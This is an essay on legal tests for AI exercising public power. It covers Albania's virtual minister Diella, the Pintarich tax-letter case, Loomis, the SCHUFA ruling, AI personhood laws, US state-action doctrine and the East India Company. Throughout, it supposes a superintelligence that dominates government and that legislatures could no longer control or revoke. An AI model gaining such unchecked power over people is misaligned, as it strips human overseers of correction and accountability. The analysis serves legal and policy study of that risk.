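Judges have ruled on whether a chatbot with the title of minister held a minister's office, and on whether a company that owned a whole town had to respect free speech as a government would. No court has had to decide whether a superintelligence governs, but these rulings show what lawyers look for when a machine does an official's work or a private body has a ruler's power. The rulings could not restrain a dominant machine, because a court needs someone who can enforce its judgments.

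### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the website where Albanians apply for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, Rama said he would entrust it with all decisions on public tenders, which would make them "100 per cent corruption-free".

President Bajram Begaj's decrees were more modest than this announcement. They appointed Rama as prime minister on 12 September and the rest of the cabinet on 15 September, and made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister for AI, but gave Diella itself no responsibility. On 18 September, Diella's avatar addressed parliament from a screen and answered critics who called it unconstitutional because it was not human. Koha's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave it part of his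 own speaking time because the decree had made it one of his responsibilities.

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or any law, and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

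The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement, which considers three kinds of case that Article 131 of the constitution allows the judges to hear:

- They can review normative acts, meaning general rules. The passages about Diella affected only the prime minister and did not by themselves create any new power or body, so there was no general rule to review.
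- They can settle disputes between branches of the state about their powers. The 39 lawmakers were not a party to any such dispute, and it had not directly harmed them, so they had no standing to raise it.
- They can review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, including a minister's. Whatever the decrees called Diella, the judges found no office-holder whose eligibility they could examine.

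The judges also made a broader statement about AI, which they noted was new to the court. They said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible and accountable for them. They derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality.

The court annulled nothing, so its statement does not amount to a ban on AI ministers. The court's other findings were enough to reject the request without it. The statement is better evidence of how the court might treat a future case in which a machine had actually awarded a contract. The judges would presumably ask which official had the legal power to award the contract, and whether that official had used that power.

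On 9 November the court published its full reasons for not treating Diella as an official. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court as describing Diella as an AI program with no legal capacity, no capacity to act independently and no rights of its own. The court concluded that the rules on ministers' eligibility do not apply to Diella, and that it is not a ministry because it has no organisational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own. The court regarded it as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional.

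The majority's argument has the odd result that Diella escaped review because it was so far from being eligible, even though eligibility rules exist to keep unsuitable candidates out of office. If a president made a ten-year-old minister of defence, a court would presumably annul the appointment, and nobody would argue that the rules did not apply because the child was too young. The majority could reply that a child can at least sign an order, whereas a decree naming a filing cabinet as minister would give nobody any power, so there would be nothing to annul.

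That reply is reasonable for Diella as it now works. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who saw no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. A state agency runs it. An actor is suing the government, saying she agreed to lend her face and voice only to the original assistant. In December 2025 a court put senior officials of the agency under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged corruption in its tenders. The prosecutors were investigating people rather than Diella, because house arrest would have no useful effect on an AI system.

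The reply would be much weaker if a machine chose the winners of tenders and no minister could overrule it. The machine might still have no legal capacity, but companies that wanted contracts would have to satisfy it. In the Tinoco case, Taft asked who actually ran Costa Rica. The Albanian judges asked what status the constitution gave Diella, which is a natural question for a domestic court but a poor way to find out who holds power.

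### A tax letter nobody meant to send

A machine that holds no office might still produce something that counts as an official decision. The Federal Court of Australia considered this in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had written to Mr Pintarich agreeing to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars. The letter described this figure as including an estimate of the interest he owed. He borrowed the money and paid, but the office told him he still owed most of the interest. An official had generated the letter by entering details into a computer template, but had never decided to cancel the interest.

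Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision to cancel it. They said a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter appeared to express a conclusion, but nobody had reached one. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as automated systems took over more of officials' work. If an agency arranges for a computer to send letters in its name, he argued, it should not be able to disown the ones it regrets. Otherwise people could never know whether to rely on a letter from the state, because they cannot see what an official was thinking.

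Kerr's view seems fairer to the taxpayer. Contract law generally holds people to what they appear to have agreed to, even if they signed without reading. The majority could answer that Parliament gave particular officials the power to cancel interest, and that a misprint should not count as an exercise of that power. That is a good reason not to bind the state to every computer error, but it is less persuasive when the agency has deliberately left the whole matter to the computer.

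A superintelligence might pass the majority's test in *Pintarich* more easily than the tax office's template did. It would weigh considerations and reach a conclusion, which at least closely resembles a mental process, but the conclusion would still not be the commissioner's. *Pintarich* therefore leaves open whether anyone has decided and whether the decision belongs to whoever has the legal power to make it. When an ordinary official decides, both questions are settled together.

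Legislatures can settle the second question by statute. Australia's Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions under the minister's control, and it treats those decisions as the minister's own. A superintelligence that the minister could not control would not meet the Act's requirement of control. Officials might still treat its decisions as the minister's, much as Japan kept up the appearance of an independent government in Manchukuo.

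### Advice that decides

Courts have an easier time when a human signs the decision, because they can treat the machine as an adviser. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did this in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the case about a secret risk score that Rost uses to illustrate problems of legitimacy. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program, rated Loomis as likely to reoffend, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

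Loomis appealed, partly because the program's maker would not reveal how the program weighed its factors, so he could not challenge them. The court upheld his sentence, holding that judges may consider such a score alongside other evidence but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also receive written warnings, for instance that the scores describe groups of offenders and not the particular person. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added in a separate opinion that judges may consider the score but not rely on it.

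It is hard to tell whether a judge has merely considered a program's output or relied on it. The sentencing judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and he was probably sincere, but people are often bad at knowing what influenced them. A judge who agrees with a program in 99 cases out of 100 might be checking it carefully each time or copying it. To find out, one would have to look at how she handles the cases where her own view differs. But if the program were much wiser than the judge, she might defer to it nearly every time, whether she was conscientious or lazy.

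Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. European regulators have advised that merely approving the computer's output does not count as human involvement, and that the person reviewing it must have the authority and competence to change it.

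In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the idea to advice. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

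Under *Loomis*, a minister who treats the universal adviser's advice as one factor among several remains the decision-maker. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the adviser decides wherever others draw strongly on its advice, which would be almost everywhere. The SCHUFA approach fits the facts better, but it covers only part of the adviser's power. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, such as a refused loan or benefit. It has little bearing on a parliament that adopts the adviser's draft bill, or on a patient who chooses to follow its medical advice.

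### Whether a machine could be a legal person

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law, for example by owning property or being sued. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman explains that legislators may grant this status because it is useful, as with companies, or because they think something deserves it for its own sake. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now.

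Existing law shows that AI systems could be legal persons, since some legal persons, including temples in India and a river in New Zealand, are not groups of human beings. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, which would make them responsible for damage they caused. The same year Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, which Chesterman regards as a publicity stunt.

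His main objection to the practical argument is that a machine's legal personality could protect its makers. If a driverless car injured a cyclist and the car were a separate legal person, the manufacturer could tell the cyclist to sue the car, which owns nothing. The law could require the car to carry insurance, but it could just as easily require the manufacturer to insure it, and the cyclist would then be paid without anyone pretending that the car had done wrong. Personality is also unnecessary for doing business, since computers already make contracts that bind the people who use them.

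The argument that non-humans deserve legal personhood has had little success even for animals. Lawyers asked New York courts to free two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. The courts accepted that chimpanzees are intelligent but refused, reasoning that rights go with duties that a chimpanzee cannot bear. Critics pointed out that babies have no duties either and are still legal persons. A superintelligence would have a stronger case than the chimpanzees under the courts' reasoning, because it could understand and carry out duties. Chesterman would also want evidence that it was conscious and could answer for its actions, and he thinks no existing AI system provides this.

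At least three American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI under their own law. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, along with plants, the weather, astronomical objects and other things. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as they were about machines. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 was more specific to AI and would have stopped AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors.

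Such laws reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions, which is one of four options Chesterman describes. States could also ban the creation of self-aware machines, let machines act for people but never in their own name, or agree on common standards through an international charter. All four options assume that human legislators would still be in charge, but Chesterman remarks that the question may one day be whether AI systems recognise people.

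### Personhood and public office

Granting or denying AI legal personhood would not by itself determine whether machines could be part of government, because constitutions set separate conditions for holding office, such as citizenship, age and election. Microsoft is a legal person, but it cannot be a judge or sit in Congress. A ten-year-old has more rights than any company but cannot be president.

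An entity without legal personality can also exercise public power. In 375 BC the Athenians passed a law about silver coins after complaints that traders were refusing good ones. Under this law, a slave owned by the city sat in the market and tested any coin in dispute. If he approved it, the seller had to accept it or lose the goods on sale that day. If it was counterfeit, he cut it through. Although he had almost none of a citizen's rights, his rulings bound citizens because the law gave those rulings legal force. He faced fifty lashes if he neglected his post.

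This is why the Albanian court's reasoning does not apply everywhere. Diella's lack of legal personality may show that it cannot be a minister under Albania's constitution, but it doesn't rule out a legal system that gives a machine the power to make binding decisions. Australia's Migration Act comes close to granting that power.

Somebody else can check both the slave and the program and take the job away. Rost similarly argues that legislatures delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor the results and revoke that power. He expects this relationship to reverse with a superintelligence, because the machine would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood the machine. A statute might still describe the machine's power as delegated, but the legislature would have no practical way to take it back.

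People can also put a machine in power without giving it either status. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised that a chatbot he called VIC would make all the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could run for office. Miller was one, so his own name went on the ballot, and he got about 3% of the vote. The law could bar the chatbot from office, but if Miller had won, stopping him from doing whatever it recommended would have been much harder.

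### Private power under the US Constitution

The universal adviser holds no office, so a court might treat it as a private body, however powerful it is. The US Constitution's protections of free speech and fair procedure mostly restrain governments, so a newspaper may refuse to print a letter, and a host may throw out a guest for his opinions. American courts apply these protections to a private body only when its conduct counts as "state action", for which they have a detailed test.

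*Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) is the classic case on private rulers. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including its streets, houses, sewers and shops, and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature on the pavement near the post office when she was told to stop. She refused, and Alabama convicted her of trespassing. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that Chickasaw worked like any other town and that its residents needed free discussion as much as anyone else, so the company could not use its ownership of the pavement to silence her.

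The Supreme Court has since read *Marsh* narrowly, so people's heavy dependence on a private owner is not enough to give that owner a government's duties. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had chosen a private non-profit corporation to run Manhattan's public access cable channels. Two producers said the corporation had suspended them for making a film that criticised it. The court held, by five votes to four, that the corporation was not a state actor. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that performing a function makes a private body a state actor only if governments have traditionally and exclusively performed that function. Running elections or a company town meets this test, but supplying electricity or resolving private disputes does not. A private body can also be a state actor if the government compels its conduct or acts jointly with it.

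The four dissenters, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the majority had asked the wrong question. They argued that the city had rights over the channels and had appointed the corporation to run them on its behalf, so the corporation also took on the city's duties.

A federal appeals court applied the narrow test to the internet in *Prager University v. Google* (2020). Prager University, a producer of short conservative videos, complained that YouTube had hidden some of its videos from users who chose a restricted setting and had limited the advertising on others. It argued that YouTube had become a public forum. The court held that hosting other people's speech is not a traditional and exclusive function of government, and that a private site does not become public property by inviting everyone to use it. It also found that *Marsh* did not apply, because YouTube does not perform all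 the functions of a town.

By these tests, most of what the universal adviser does is private. It gives advice, as doctors and newspapers do. Settling a quarrel between two neighbours over a strip of land would also be private. If the land registry accepted only the adviser's form, that would be state action by the registry, so the neighbours would have to sue the registry rather than the adviser. The adviser would become a state actor if a government had it run an election, or perhaps if officials worked so closely with it that a court could not separate their decisions from its own.

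The test is also based on what governments have traditionally done, so it cannot cover a task that a superintelligence invents. If the adviser created a new kind of contract that everyone came to depend on, it could control a large part of economic life without taking over any function that American courts reserve for the state.

There is a good reason not to make power alone the test. If a large audience made a newspaper count as the state, the most popular newspapers would lose the right to choose what they print. This reason concerns who should have a government's constitutional duties, and it doesn't support the claim that powerful private bodies never govern. Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks that ordinary firms govern their workers, could accept all three rulings.

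### The East India Company

The East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, came to govern by almost any standard. In 1765, after the Company's army had defeated him and his allies, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect taxes and administer civil justice in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for a yearly tribute. At first the Company left most of the work to Indian officials and kept the local ruler, the nawab, in place, so it had the revenue without much of the responsibility. It went on collecting taxes when famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769 and 1770, and took over the administration directly in 1772.

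By the early nineteenth century the Company had courts, tax collectors and an army of about 200,000 men. English judges had already dealt with it as a sovereign in 1793, when the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by the Nawab of the Carnatic over revenues that the Company had taken from his lands. The judges treated the agreement between them as a treaty between two states, which an English court could not enforce. The Company avoided the suit because it had acted as a state, even though it owed its existence to English law.

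Adam Smith complained in *The Wealth of Nations* that merchants seemed unable to think of themselves as sovereigns even after they had become sovereigns. They still treated the government of Bengal as an appendix to their trade. This suggests that a body can govern without meaning to, and even while it regards governing as a sideline. A superintelligence that began by selling advice and ended up collecting taxes could likewise be a government without calling itself one.

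The Company also shows how a legal order can take back power from a private ruler. Parliament began to regulate its rule in 1773, put it under a government board in 1784, and ended its trading rights in the 1830s, leaving government as its only business. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred India to the Crown. Parliament could do this because the Company depended on a British charter, British troops and, at times, British loans. A dominant superintelligence would depend on no such support, so legislators would have to settle its status before it became dominant.

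Domestic law would treat the open ruler as a usurper until a constitution gave it an office, even though it would do everything a government does. American law would mostly treat the universal adviser as a private body, while Europe's rules on automated decisions would treat it as the decision-maker wherever officials rely heavily on its advice. The hidden guardian takes over part of national defence, and the indifferent power takes land. Courts associate both defence and the taking of land with the state, but neither the guardian nor the indifferent power holds an office or delegated authority.
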